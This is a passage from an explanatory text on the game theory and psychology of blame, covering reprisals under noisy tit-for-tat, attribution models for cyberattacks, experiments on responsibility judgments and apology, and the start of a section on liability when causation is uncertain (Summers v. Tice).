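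Fran and Saul's problem differs from the accusation game because most people in shared conflicts would rather exchange apologies than receive one without giving one, as Chaudhry explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Is Apologizing So Hard?* (2025). This makes it closer to the stag hunt. Suppose each person gets 1 if both apologize, −3 if they apologize alone, and 0 if they don't apologize. Fran should apologize first only if she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that Saul will reciprocate. A mutual friend could end the stalemate by assuring each that the other is ready to apologize. A similar assurance would not help the two parties before the judge, because each would still do better by accusing an opponent who had promised to keep quiet.

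Fran also has to consider that if only she apologizes, she would give up her right to retaliate while Saul would keep his right to punish her, according to Chaudhry and Burdea.

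## Predicting reprisals when attribution is uncertain

An accusation brings blame on the accused or lowers their standing. If the accuser also punishes them, the accused may punish back, and a single mistake can then start a long series of reprisals. How long the reprisals last depends on what each side can work out about who did what and whether it was intentional.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

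Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly. In each round, each can cooperate, which lowers their own score by 1 and raises the other's by 3, or defect, which changes neither score. Both gain 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. *Tit-for-tat*, a strategy that did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose both use it, and Alice defects by mistake in round 2. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect.

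| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| Bob | C | C | D | C | D | C |

Bob punishes the mistake in round 3, Alice punishes his punishment in round 4, and so on until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake may restore cooperation or leave both of them defecting in every round.

To find the long-run result, note that every move copies the other player's last move unless an error reverses it. If errors have probability e, and a move in round t is cooperative with probability pₜ, then

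$$p_{t+1}=(1-e)\,p_t+e\,(1-p_t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2e)^t$$

when play starts with full cooperation. The last term shrinks towards 0 for any small e above 0, so cooperation falls to one half. Making errors rarer only delays this. With an error rate of 1%, cooperation is down to 57% after 100 rounds. With a rate of 0.1%, it takes 1,000 rounds to fall that far.

When errors are rare, fewer series of reprisals start, but each lasts longer because it takes another error to end it. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, point out that a series lasts roughly 1/e rounds. In the long run, Alice and Bob spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of moves, and their average payoff is 1 instead of 2. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had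 already shown that tit-for-tat's performance drops sharply even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

Taking turns doesn't make tit-for-tat players cooperate more often. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), one player's mistake makes both defect until the next mistake. Each move still copies the one before it, so the long-run rate of cooperation is again one half.

### Generous and contrite players

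A generous player sometimes cooperates after a defection. If Alice and Bob each forgive one defection in three, every reprisal has a 2/3 chance of provoking another, so a mistake leads to two reprisals on average. With an error rate of 1%, they cooperate about 97% of the time.

A player who forgives too often can be exploited. Someone who always defects against a player this forgiving receives 3 in every third round, an average of 1 per round, compared with 2 for cooperating. Defecting would earn more only if the player forgave more than two defections in three. Molander showed that some unconditional generosity can repair tit-for-tat without making it exploitable. When players take turns, however, *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that errors must be rare enough and that a player who defected in the last round must forgive the other's defection with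 one particular probability. With these payoffs and a 1% error rate, that probability is about 66%.

A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts one reprisal without retaliating. The next table shows the results when both players are contrite and under a rule that Yi and colleagues propose. Each cell lists Alice's move, then Bob's.

| Both players use | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
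|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Yi and colleagues' rule | D, C | D, D | C, D | C, C |

Under Yi and colleagues' rule, Alice plays tit-for-tat until she notices an error of her own, and then does the opposite of Bob's last move until they are both cooperating again. If Bob alone defects twice in a row, she goes back to tit-for-tat. She therefore has to track only her own errors and never has to judge Bob's conduct. The rule came from a search of all 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds. One criterion was that a strategy must exploit players who always cooperate, because a population that tolerates them becomes vulnerable to defectors. So if Alice defects by mistake against someone who never retaliates, she keeps defecting.

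Contrition works only if the offender knows about the offence. Suppose Alice cooperates in round 2 but Bob thinks she defected. He punishes her in round 3. Alice believes she has done nothing wrong, so she punishes him in round 4. Bob considers the matter settled by then, so he sees her move as a new offence. They keep taking turns punishing each other, as they would under ordinary tit-for-tat, each convinced that the other started it. Generosity would still end the cycle, because forgiving doesn't require agreement about who was at fault.

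*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the two remedies, generosity and contrition, for errors in carrying out a choice. Generosity is highly effective against players who haven't adapted to noise, and contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. Later work mostly supports some forgiveness. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) simulates games in which players can keep changing their actions until a deadline, and finds that limited retaliation improves relative to permanent retaliation as the error rate rises from 2% to 30%. Gevers and Yorke-Smith find that harsher environments encourage more generosity. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, finds that noise reduced people's cooperation when their partner followed strict tit-for-tat.

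### When a victim does better to say nothing

Unlike a tit-for-tat player, who answers every defection, many victims of real attacks stay silent. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (2017), Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, including Axelrod, explain such cases with a game between one potential attacker and one victim.

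The attacker is either *vulnerable*, meaning that public blame would hurt it, or not. It might be vulnerable because the victim can hit back, or because exposure would embarrass it politically. The victim is either *knowledgeable*, meaning that it knows whether the attacker is vulnerable, or not. An attack gives the attacker G and costs the victim L. What happens next depends on the victim's response:

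| Victim's response | Attacker's payoff | Knowledgeable victim's payoff | Other victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames a vulnerable attacker | G − l | −L + g | −L + g |
| Blames an invulnerable attacker | G | −L − c | −L − C |
| Says nothing | G | −L − N | −L − n |

A victim looks weak if it blames an attacker it cannot hurt, and weaker still if it had little evidence, so C is at least as large as c. Staying silent also harms the victim, for example by angering the public. This harm is greater when the victim clearly knows what happened, so N is at least as large as n.

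A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if N is greater than c, that is, if silence would cost more than a futile accusation. A victim without this knowledge has to rely on v, its probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming gives it vg − (1 − v)C on average, and silence gives it −n, so it should blame when

$$v>\frac{C-n}{g+C}$$

With g = 4, C = 6 and n = 1, the threshold is 50%. If public anger raised n to 4, the threshold would fall to 20%, although the evidence would be no better. L does not appear in the formula because the damage is already done. A very harmful attack makes blame more likely only by raising n, the penalty for staying silent.

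The attacker anticipates how the victim will respond. An invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable attacker that expects to be blamed attacks only if G is greater than l. If it expects the victim to blame it only when the victim is knowledgeable, which has probability k, it attacks when G is greater than kl.

The model therefore predicts attacks without blame in two situations. In the first, the victim knows that blaming the attacker won't hurt it, and staying silent does the victim little harm. In the second, the victim doesn't know whether blame would hurt the attacker and isn't confident enough to risk it. Edwards and colleagues place Syria in the first situation. Their example of rising pressure to assign blame is the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee. The US government was slow to name Russia and did so as public anger grew, even though President Obama doubted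 that shaming would have much effect there. Outsiders will often be wrong if they assume that a silent victim doesn't know who attacked it.

Edwards and colleagues assume that an uninformed victim acts on its pre-attack estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, but the attack itself is evidence. If the fear of blame deters every vulnerable attacker, only invulnerable ones attack, and an uninformed victim that understands this should not blame anyone. Vulnerable attackers could then attack safely. With the numbers above for n = 1, plus G = 2, l = 5, v = 80% and k = 20%, vulnerable attackers never attack in the published analysis. If the victim updates its beliefs after an attack, vulnerable attackers attack a quarter of the time in equilibrium. An uninformed victim is then exactly 50% sure that its attacker is vulnerable, and blames it a quarter of the time. Blame still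 deters attacks, but less than the original analysis implies.

Edwards and colleagues also conclude that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution. This seems too strong even in their own model, where a vulnerable attacker with G between kl and l will attack a victim that is neither informed nor confident, but would stop if it knew the victim had become knowledgeable. Elsewhere they say that peace would be more stable if both sides could attribute attacks well, since a country that can't is a likely victim and may decide to strike first.

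A third party or an accident can also break the peace. If the victim wrongly blames its rival and retaliates, the rival becomes a victim too and must decide whether to respond. Sometimes a government deliberately blames a party that did not act. In 2008, after Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel warned that it would hold Hamas accountable for every attack from there. This is closer to assigning forward responsibility than to determining who fired the rockets, because the warning gives Hamas a reason to use its power to prevent attacks.

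### How one attacker hides behind another

Real victims often have several suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and wants to punish only the guilty one. At most one attacker has an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender then sees a noisy signal, which may be a false alarm, miss an attack, or point to the wrong attacker.

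The defender calculates how likely each suspect is to be guilty and punishes those whose probability of guilt is above a threshold. An attacker attacks if its gain exceeds how much attacking raises its chance of punishment, with the loss from punishment set at 1.

In one of their examples, Iran is the defender and the possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia. In any period, there is a 1/3 chance that Israel can attack, a 1/3 chance that Saudi Arabia can, and a 1/3 chance that neither can. There are no false alarms, and an attack produces these signals:

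| Attacker | No signal | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran punishes a suspect only if it is at least 75% sure. Israel's gain from an attack is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 otherwise. Saudi Arabia's is 1 or 0.25, with equal probability. In equilibrium each attacks only when its gain is 1, so Israel takes 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia 50%. After signal 1, the probability that Israel is guilty is

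$$\frac{0.8\times\frac23}{0.8\times\frac23+0.5\times\frac13}\approx0.76$$

That is just enough for Iran to punish Israel. Signal 2 can come only from Saudi Arabia, so Iran punishes it then.

Now suppose Saudi Arabia becomes more aggressive, and its gain is 1 with probability 0.6. The probability that Israel caused signal 1 falls to 0.73, even though Israel has not changed, and Iran is no longer sure enough to punish it. Israel can then profit from attacks worth only 0.5. But as Israel attacks more often, the probability that it caused signal 1 rises again. A recalculation with these numbers shows that Israel's attack rate stops rising when it attacks at 90% of its opportunities. Iran is then exactly 75% sure after signal 1 that Israel caused it, and punishes Israel three times out of four.

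This is a general result. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they may attack more. Baliga and colleagues also prove that there is only one equilibrium, so the attackers cannot drive each other into ever more attacks. How suspect each attacker is depends on how often it attacks relative to the others, so if all of them attacked twice as often, each would be at least as suspect as before.

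Attackers can also exploit suspicion. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model predicts that attackers will imitate rivals that are aggressive and, less obviously, rivals whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to such a rival is especially convincing.

### When better attribution weakens deterrence

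Suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these now produce signal 2, which used to come only from Saudi attacks. At the old rates of attack, the probability that signal 2 came from Saudi Arabia drops from 100% to 38%, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. This raises the Saudi share of the attacks that produce signal 1, so Iran is only 62% sure that such an attack was Israeli and stops punishing Israel too. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity. The chance of an attack in a given period rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran now detects every Israeli attack.

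Better evidence can lead to more attacks even with a single suspect. Suppose an alarm follows 3/4 of attacks and 1/4 of periods without one. The suspect gains 1/3 as much from an attack as it loses from being punished, and the defender punishes if it is at least 50% sure. In equilibrium the suspect attacks a quarter of the time, so the alarm is right half the time. Now suppose investigators can find code that proves guilt, but only after a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code then follows half of all attacks and still follows a quarter of quiet periods, so it is weaker evidence than the original alarm. Certain punishment after a quarter of attacks is not enough to deter the suspect, and in the new equilibrium it attacks a third of the time.

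Other improvements always help in this model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify who made them. Even missing an attack is better than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party.

Pairwise identifiability helped the repeated partners because they could reward and punish each other through future play. By contrast, the defender in Baliga and colleagues' model decides only after an attack whether to punish. It can no longer prevent the attack, so it considers only whether it has the right culprit.

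### What commitment changes

A defender that can commit to an announced policy will also consider the attacks that the policy deters. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker then attacks more than it would without commitment. For each attacker, there is at least one signal after which the defender is at least as likely to punish that attacker as it would be without commitment. But the best policy can be more lenient after weak evidence than the defender would be without commitment.

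In another of their examples, a single suspect has an opportunity to attack half the time. A weak signal is equally likely with or without an attack, and a strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one. Without commitment, the defender punishes half the time after either signal, and the suspect attacks at every opportunity. With commitment, the defender punishes three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. This deters attacks that would gain the suspect little and cuts the chance of an attack from 1/2 to 1/4. The weak signal is then a false alarm three times out of four, so the defender has good reason to ignore it.

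The policy should also concentrate on the suspects that punishment is most likely to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. A defender may do better to rule out mild penalties in advance. If a mild penalty is available, an unsure defender will be tempted to use it where it would otherwise have used a harsh one, and attackers will expect this.

### Why a long conflict says little about who began it

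In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers never respond to being punished. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, model groups that respond to each other across generations, and ask why their conflicts end.

Two groups take turns to act. Each new generation of leaders sees only how the other group's last generation treated it, then decides how to treat that group's next generation. Peaceful acts are sometimes mistaken for aggression, but never the reverse. A few groups are always aggressive. A normal group prefers to act the way it expects the other side to act, whether peacefully or aggressively.

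Let μ₀ be the initial probability that the other group is of the aggressive type, and π the probability that a peaceful act looks aggressive. If the other group is aggressive, the leaders are certain to see aggression. If it is normal, they see aggression only if somebody has misperceived something in one of the t periods so far, since a single misperception starts a series of reprisals. The probability that the other group is aggressive, given what they see, is therefore

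$$\mu_t=\frac{\mu_0}{\mu_0+(1-\mu_0)\bigl(1-(1-\pi)^t\bigr)}$$

For an invented example, let μ₀ be 10% and π be 5%:

| Periods in which a mistake could have happened | Chance that two normal groups would be in conflict by now | Probability that the other group is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 11 | 43% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 11% |

At first, aggression is strong evidence that the other group isn't normal, because two normal groups would rarely have fallen into conflict so soon. After 50 periods, even two normal groups would almost certainly have done so, and the leaders' estimate of the probability that the other group isn't normal is back close to the initial 10%.

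Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, conflict 0, and being peaceful towards an aggressor −3. Leaders will then try peace if they think the other group is less than 21% likely to be aggressive. They reach that point in period 11. If the other group is normal and correctly sees the gesture as peaceful, peace returns and lasts until the next misperception.

The timing of peace depends on the number of chances for a mistake, not on how long the fighting has lasted. A conflict that began in period 10 also ends in period 11, because nobody knows when it began. This result is an artifact of assuming that everyone can count periods. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that leaders who don't know the date try peace at random instead. With the same numbers, they would try peace about 7% of the time after seeing aggression.

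Ignorance about who began the conflict also keeps it going. If leaders discovered that their own side had started it, they would realize that the other side was only responding and would make peace at once. A contrite tit-for-tat player similarly does not retaliate when its own defection provoked the other side's.

Conflict can remain common even when misperceptions are rare. Aggression is then more convincing evidence of bad intent, so each conflict lasts longer. In the version without dates, with the same payoffs and the same 10%, two normal groups are in apparent conflict about a third of the time, however small π becomes. Under tit-for-tat, the share is one half, again however small π becomes. Unlike under tit-for-tat, groups in the version without dates can avoid this persistent conflict if π and the initial suspicion μ₀ are both close to 0.

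Leaders still try peace again and again if they see any fixed number of past acts, or if they remember a limited number of old grievances forever. This result depends on each group preferring to match the other's action. If each group did better by attacking whatever the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, they would fight forever.

The evidence is mixed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite one study that is consistent with a cycle of violence between Israelis and Palestinians and refer readers to another for comparison. They also mention a rival model in which groups accumulate information about each other and end in permanent war or peace. Some of their examples fit the mechanism loosely. Colombia's civil wars gave way to peace after a 1957 power-sharing agreement led in part by hard-liners, but nobody negotiates in the model.

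### Whether reprisals persist

| Model | What the punisher doesn't know | What happens to reprisals |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with errors | Whether a defection was deliberate | They continue until another error |
| Generous tit-for-tat | The same | They usually stop after a few rounds |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | The same, but offenders know their own errors | They stop after one round, unless someone misperceived a move |
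| Cyberattack and blame | Whether blame will hurt the attacker | There is at most one, and often none |
| Several possible attackers | Who attacked, or whether anyone did | There is one round, sometimes against an innocent party |
| Conflict cycles | Whether the other side is aggressive | They continue until aggression is weak evidence, then start again after the next mistake |

The most important difference for a feud is whether the parties respond automatically or draw inferences. Ordinary tit-for-tat players learn nothing from reprisals, however long the feud lasts. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, leaders eventually conclude that another reprisal carries very little information, and they stop retaliating.

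None of these models covers a group in which everyone can both attack and retaliate, but Baliga and colleagues sketch what might happen in one. If B attacks A, and A blames C and punishes it, C may correctly identify A and strike back. A and C are then in conflict over an attack that B made, and B goes unpunished. But if C can't tell who hit it, it may do nothing. For instance, if C thinks A and B are equally likely to be responsible and punishes only when it is at least 60% sure, the reprisals stop there. Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution might in this way prevent wider escalation.

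## Checking the predictions against how people behave

Misattribution can start or stop a chain of reprisals only if people assign blame and respond to accusations roughly as the models assume. Psychologists have studied both steps, mostly in separate experiments. In experiments on blame, observers usually rate the members of a team that won or lost under known rules. In experiments on responses to accusations, the people at fault talk to each other.

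### Counting triangles

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, ran the first experimental test of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Each of the 69 participants was on a team with three computer players, and all four had to count the triangles in a complicated diagram that the participant saw for 12 seconds. Some teams won if their errors added up to six or less, some if every player came within two of the right answer, and some if at least one player was exactly right. After each of ten rounds, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result, including their own, from 0 to 10.

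Suppose a team wins only if every player's answer is within two of the correct one, and the players' errors are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The team loses, and neither of the two worst players could have saved it alone, so nobody's answer is a but-for cause of the loss. Chockler and Halpern's score gives 1/2 to each of those two players and 0 to the others. A cruder rule would blame all four in proportion to their errors.

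Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared all three rules with each participant's ratings. The median correlation was 0.61 for the degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. The degree of responsibility fit the ratings of 52 participants best, and the size of the error fit those of the other 17 best. But participants gave more blame to a player who missed by 4 than to one who missed by 3, even when both were over the limit. Chockler and Halpern's score is the same for both players unless the modeller adds weights.

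### Whose success matters

If observers split one unit of blame equally among the players who failed, each player's blame would also rise as fewer failed. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) uses teams designed to distinguish this rule from Chockler and Halpern's. One team wins only if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. The table gives A's blame under each rule when that team loses.

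| Who failed | Other changes needed to make A decisive | A's degree of responsibility | A's equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Everyone except C | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Everyone except B | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Observers blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had. Equal sharing predicts no difference, because three players failed each time.

When all four failed, observers blamed C and D more than A and B, although each player was two changes away from being decisive. The only way to make A decisive is to change C and D, but there are two ways to make C decisive, by changing D and either A or B. This supports Halpern's suggestion that a score should count the ways to make a player decisive as well as the changes needed.

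The original score does worse on a simpler case, in which two teammates both fail. Each player scores 1 if one success would have been enough, because either could have saved the team alone, and 1/2 if both had to succeed. People show the opposite pattern, assigning more responsibility when both had to succeed.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, explain this by adding a second factor, how necessary a player looked before anyone played. A player whose success is essential has a necessity of 1, and each of two interchangeable players has a necessity of 1/2. They asked 40 people to rate players in game-show teams on a scale from 0 to 100. In one comparison, the player was one change away from being decisive in both cases, but the average rating was 66 when the player had looked more necessary and 25 when the player had looked less necessary.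 With necessity held constant, the average rose from 48 when it would have taken two changes to make the player decisive to 58 for one change and 82 or 90 for none. So people respond to how close someone came to being decisive, but that alone does not predict their judgments.

Splitting one unit of blame according to the Shapley value would not predict these ratings either, because it gives two identical teammates 1/2 each whether the team needed one success or two. Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people do not limit themselves to dividing a fixed amount of blame. The sliders made this easy, though, because the ratings did not have to add up to a set total, as the shares must when a judge divides a bill.

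### Committee votes

Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, including Halpern, report a larger test in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (2021). They showed 208 people a selection from 170 votes by committees of three or five, with each member's party, each member's vote and the number of yes votes needed. Participants held a member more responsible the closer their vote came to being decisive, and when it was surprising given their party and how the others voted. Each additional member who voted the same way lowered the rating by about 6 points out of 100.

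That drop supports the decisive voters' objection to being given a score of 1 in a 100–99 election. In a smaller experiment with 40 people, participants rated a decisive yes vote 22 points more important when it was the only one the policy needed than when the policy needed five.

In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum had already analysed what appear to be the same 208 people's answers, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In their analysis, how close a vote was to being decisive and prior necessity together explain 33% of the variation in average ratings. Adding how normal the vote was and whether the policy passed raises this to 62%.

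Langenhoff and colleagues also asked about votes with moral consequences, such as one to bring back corporal punishment in schools. A vote's importance to the result mattered more for judgments of responsibility, while surprise mattered more for judgments of how wrong the vote was. This supports scoring what an act caused separately from how the agent chose, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, but it does not show that their formula for blameworthiness matches people's judgments.

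### What each fisherman should have expected

*Go fishing! Responsibility judgments when cooperation breaks down* (Allen, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which expectations play a larger part. Three fishermen live apart and cannot communicate. Fallen trees block the road to their village, and each man must decide whether to fish or clear the road. A man of strength 2, for example, can catch two sacks of fish or remove two trees. If the road is clear by evening, they sell the fish and share the money equally; otherwise they get nothing.

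Allen and colleagues first asked 50 people what one of the fishermen should do in various situations. A model in which the fishermen try to predict one another's choices matched the answers closely. They then asked another 60 people how much each man was to blame when the group did worse than it could have. Their model of blame combines how unexpected a man's choice was with how close it came to deciding the outcome.

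Measuring that closeness requires deciding what counts as success. Suppose three trees block the road, and the men have strengths 2, 1 and 3. Only the man of strength 2 goes to clear it, so the village earns nothing. If only the best result counts as success, the smallest change that would have produced it is for the weakest man to join him while the strongest keeps fishing, so the weakest is decisive and the strongest has no responsibility. If any income counts as success, both are decisive, because either could have finished clearing the road. The first standard fitted the ratings much better overall (0.82 against 0.39), but the two did about equally well in cases where the village earned nothing.

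The next table shows how closely the predictions in three experiments correlated with people's average ratings. These correlations are not comparable with the 0.61 from the triangle game, which describes individuals, because averaging hides disagreement between people.

| Experiment | Closeness to being decisive | Added factor alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-show teams | 0.77 | 0.67 (prior necessity) | 0.90 |
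| Fishermen | 0.82 | 0.85 (unexpected choice) | 0.91 |
| Committee votes | 0.76 (with the number of like votes) | 0.29 (surprise) | 0.77 |

Surprise adds much less for voters than for fishermen, possibly because an unexpected choice in the fishing game is usually a mistake, while a politician who breaks with the party may have a good reason. The fishing result may also overstate the model's accuracy, since Allen and colleagues chose its settings to fit the same ratings, and only people who solved at least six of seven practice problems could take part.

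### Influence, punishment and the untested definitions

In models of play over time, one person's act can change what others do. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, asked 50 people to rate voters whose votes counted equally. On a 10-point scale, voters who knew that others could see their vote averaged 8.3, compared with 7.6 for voters who neither saw another vote nor showed their own. Whether the people watching then voted the same way made no clear difference to the ratings. In a version with gears instead of voters, a gear that could turn others scored 9.0 when all of them turned and 7.3 when none did. The gear ratings fit a causal model in which influence counts only if it has an effect. People seem to have judged voters by their opportunity to influence others, whether or not the others followed.

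People give up nothing when they rate others on a slider, so it is useful to know whether they punish in the same pattern. Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) had five voters decide, one after another, how to divide money between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. On the whole, recipients responded to how each person had voted and whether that vote was pivotal, but did not treat the first voter differently for having gone first. Individuals varied widely, and some attributed little or no responsibility to anyone. A model that predicts the average well may therefore be poor at predicting whom a particular victim will punish.

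None of these experiments varies the cost to an agent of acting differently, so they do not test Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's discount for cost. Friedenberg and Halpern planned experiments on whether people blame a group less when coordination would have been difficult, and whether a member's potential contribution affects that member's blame. They do not appear to have published any. The fishing experiment cannot fill this gap, because its fishermen never have a way to coordinate.

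Participants in the team experiments also knew the rules and what everyone had done. Their results therefore support some of the scores for known causes, but are little evidence about how people blame each other when causes are uncertain. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that in a real dispute, people are good at building causal models that favour their own side.

### When blame brings blame

In an experiment reported in Eva Chen and Shereen Chaudhry's *To blame or to apologize?* (2023), 200 pairs of online workers played a game for money and lost, with both partners at fault. One partner in each pair then started a conversation. Chaudhry told Chicago Booth Review that some of these first speakers could send only an accusation and the rest only an apology. Partners who received an accusation were much more likely to accuse back than to apologize, and those who received an apology were much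 more likely to apologize in return.

The experimenters decided which kind of message each opener sent, so the message must have caused the difference. Mutual blame can therefore begin with a single accusation, even without a judge. But the result does not show why people accuse back. They might be returning unkindness, or they might be correcting the accuser's account, because an accusation with no admission of fault suggests that the accuser thinks the other person is entirely at fault.

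To separate these motives, Chen and Chaudhry recorded Zoom conversations between 119 pairs of people who already knew each other, such as siblings, roommates and spouses. One person in each pair chose a real conflict that they considered entirely the other's fault, and opened with an accusation. Beforehand, the other person reported how much they thought they were to blame and how much they believed the accuser blamed them. The gap between the two answers measures how much undeserved blame they felt they were getting.

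The larger the gap, the more likely people were to blame the accuser in return (rank correlation 0.36). If people only returned the treatment they received, the gap should not have mattered, because every accuser opened with blame. But undeserved blame may also make people angrier and more eager to retaliate, so the correlation is not enough to tell why they blamed the accuser.

A further experiment varied what people believed about the accuser. Participants imagined that they and a colleague had failed at a joint project and that the colleague began by blaming them. Some learned in advance that the colleague shared their view of how much each was to blame. These participants blamed the colleague in return less often, although they faced the same kind of accusation. The difference was modest, equivalent in size to a fall from 50% to 34%.

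The desire to correct the record explains this result well, since informed participants had less to correct. Simple reciprocity does not explain it, because the colleague had still blamed them, and an accusation might even seem more hostile when the accuser knows it is one-sided. People could still have both motives.

### What this means for accusation circles

The Zoom study measured nearly the same gap between accuser and accused that a circle of sincere accusations requires, but it measured the gap as the accused perceived it, and the accused can be wrong about what the accuser thinks. Suppose two colleagues both think each deserves half the blame, and one mentions only the other's mistake. The other may infer that the speaker accepts no blame, and reply with an accusation to correct a disagreement they do not have. The model of sincere accusations predicts silence here, because neither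 colleague thinks the other deserves more of the blame.

The same gap affects how much blame the two parties accept in total. The accusers in the Zoom study had picked conflicts for which they accepted no blame, so the two shares added up to less than 100% whenever the other person accepted less than full blame. We would expect such totals if people tend to accept too little blame for joint failures. But the study cannot show how common that tendency is, because accusers were asked to choose one-sided conflicts.

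Another imagined failure more strongly supports the idea that people compare their own fault with their accuser's. Participants who were less to blame than their colleague in the scenario returned blame far more often than those who were more to blame. The difference was equivalent to 72% versus 28%.

Imagined scenarios can isolate the effect of a belief, but they cannot show that people would keep that belief during a quarrel. A participant who reads that a colleague agrees with them has no reason to doubt it, whereas a spouse in the middle of an argument might not believe the same assurance. In one of these studies, participants also chose their replies from eight prepared options. The Zoom conversations avoided these problems but did not assign beliefs at random. An experiment that corrected one person's belief about the other just before a real conversation would combine the strengths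 of both methods.

Chen and Chaudhry presented this work on posters and do not appear to have published it as a journal article. Their studies do not test the strategic predictions, because no judge was dividing a loss and nobody could save money by accusing someone else. The studies also do not show how long mutual blame lasts, because Chen and Chaudhry measured whether people returned blame but not how the quarrel ended.

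### Waiting for the other person to apologize

When both people are at fault, they may also say nothing. In surveys at three public talks, Chaudhry and Valeria Burdea asked people to recall such a conflict. Chicago Booth Review's *Line of Inquiry* (2023) reports that respondents expected to feel good about apologizing first if the other person apologized too, and bad if that person did not. They expected forgiveness alone to please them less than an apology in return. These answers fit the stag-hunt version of the apology problem.

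Chaudhry and Burdea then tested whether such expectations change behaviour. They set up a task in which each member of a pair caused the other to lose money, and gave one member the first chance to send a message. They ran the experiment during the ten days between Rosh Hashanah and Yom Kippur, when observant Jews are more likely to apologize. Of the first movers who learned that their partner was observing this period, 26% apologized, compared with 17% of those who learned that their partner was not.

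If people had wanted to apologize or keep quiet regardless of what the other person did, this information should have made no difference. But it might have influenced them for another reason, for instance by making an observant partner seem kinder. Even when first movers had reason to expect an apology back, nearly three quarters of them did not apologize.

Some of their caution may be unnecessary. In the experiment with 200 pairs, people who received an apology usually apologized in return, and Chaudhry says that a first apology often makes the other person less defensive and more willing to admit fault. Two people who both underestimate this effect could stay silent even though each would gladly return an apology.

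In another laboratory task, Chaudhry and Burdea made one partner clearly more to blame. That partner was much more likely to apologize first, while the other tended to wait. If each partner thinks the other is more at fault, both may wait. The same private scores can therefore lead to mutual accusation or mutual silence, so knowing the scores is not enough to predict which will happen.

People who do break the silence often start with an accusation. When Chaudhry asked people how they would open a conversation about an unresolved conflict, the most common approach was to blame the other person without apologizing. Some apologized for their own fault while pointing out the other's, which avoids seeming to accept all the blame. When she told people their goal was to get an apology, about 60% chose to blame without apologizing. That approach mostly brought blame in return when the 200 pairs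 tried it.

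## Choosing a liability rule when the cause cannot be determined

A court has to decide who pays for an injury even when nobody can find out who caused it. Three tests help in comparing the rules it might use: whether a rule spares people who did not cause the harm, whether it leads people to take care, and whether it gives the parties a reason to accuse each other.

Some rules do well on one test and badly on another, partly because the tests concern different moments. Ben-Shahar (1999), in *Causation and Forseeability*, distinguishes retrospective causation (the but-for test) from prospective causation (whether the act made harm more likely). Sparing the innocent depends on retrospective causation, while encouraging care depends on prospective causation, because people choose their precautions before they know what will happen.

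### Two hunters and one shot

On 20 November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson, according to FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary*. Both companions fired negligently in his direction and a shot hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell whose gun it came from.

A victim normally has to prove that the defendant caused the injury. If Tice and Simonson had accused each other under that rule, each would have created enough doubt to escape liability, and Summers would have received no compensation.

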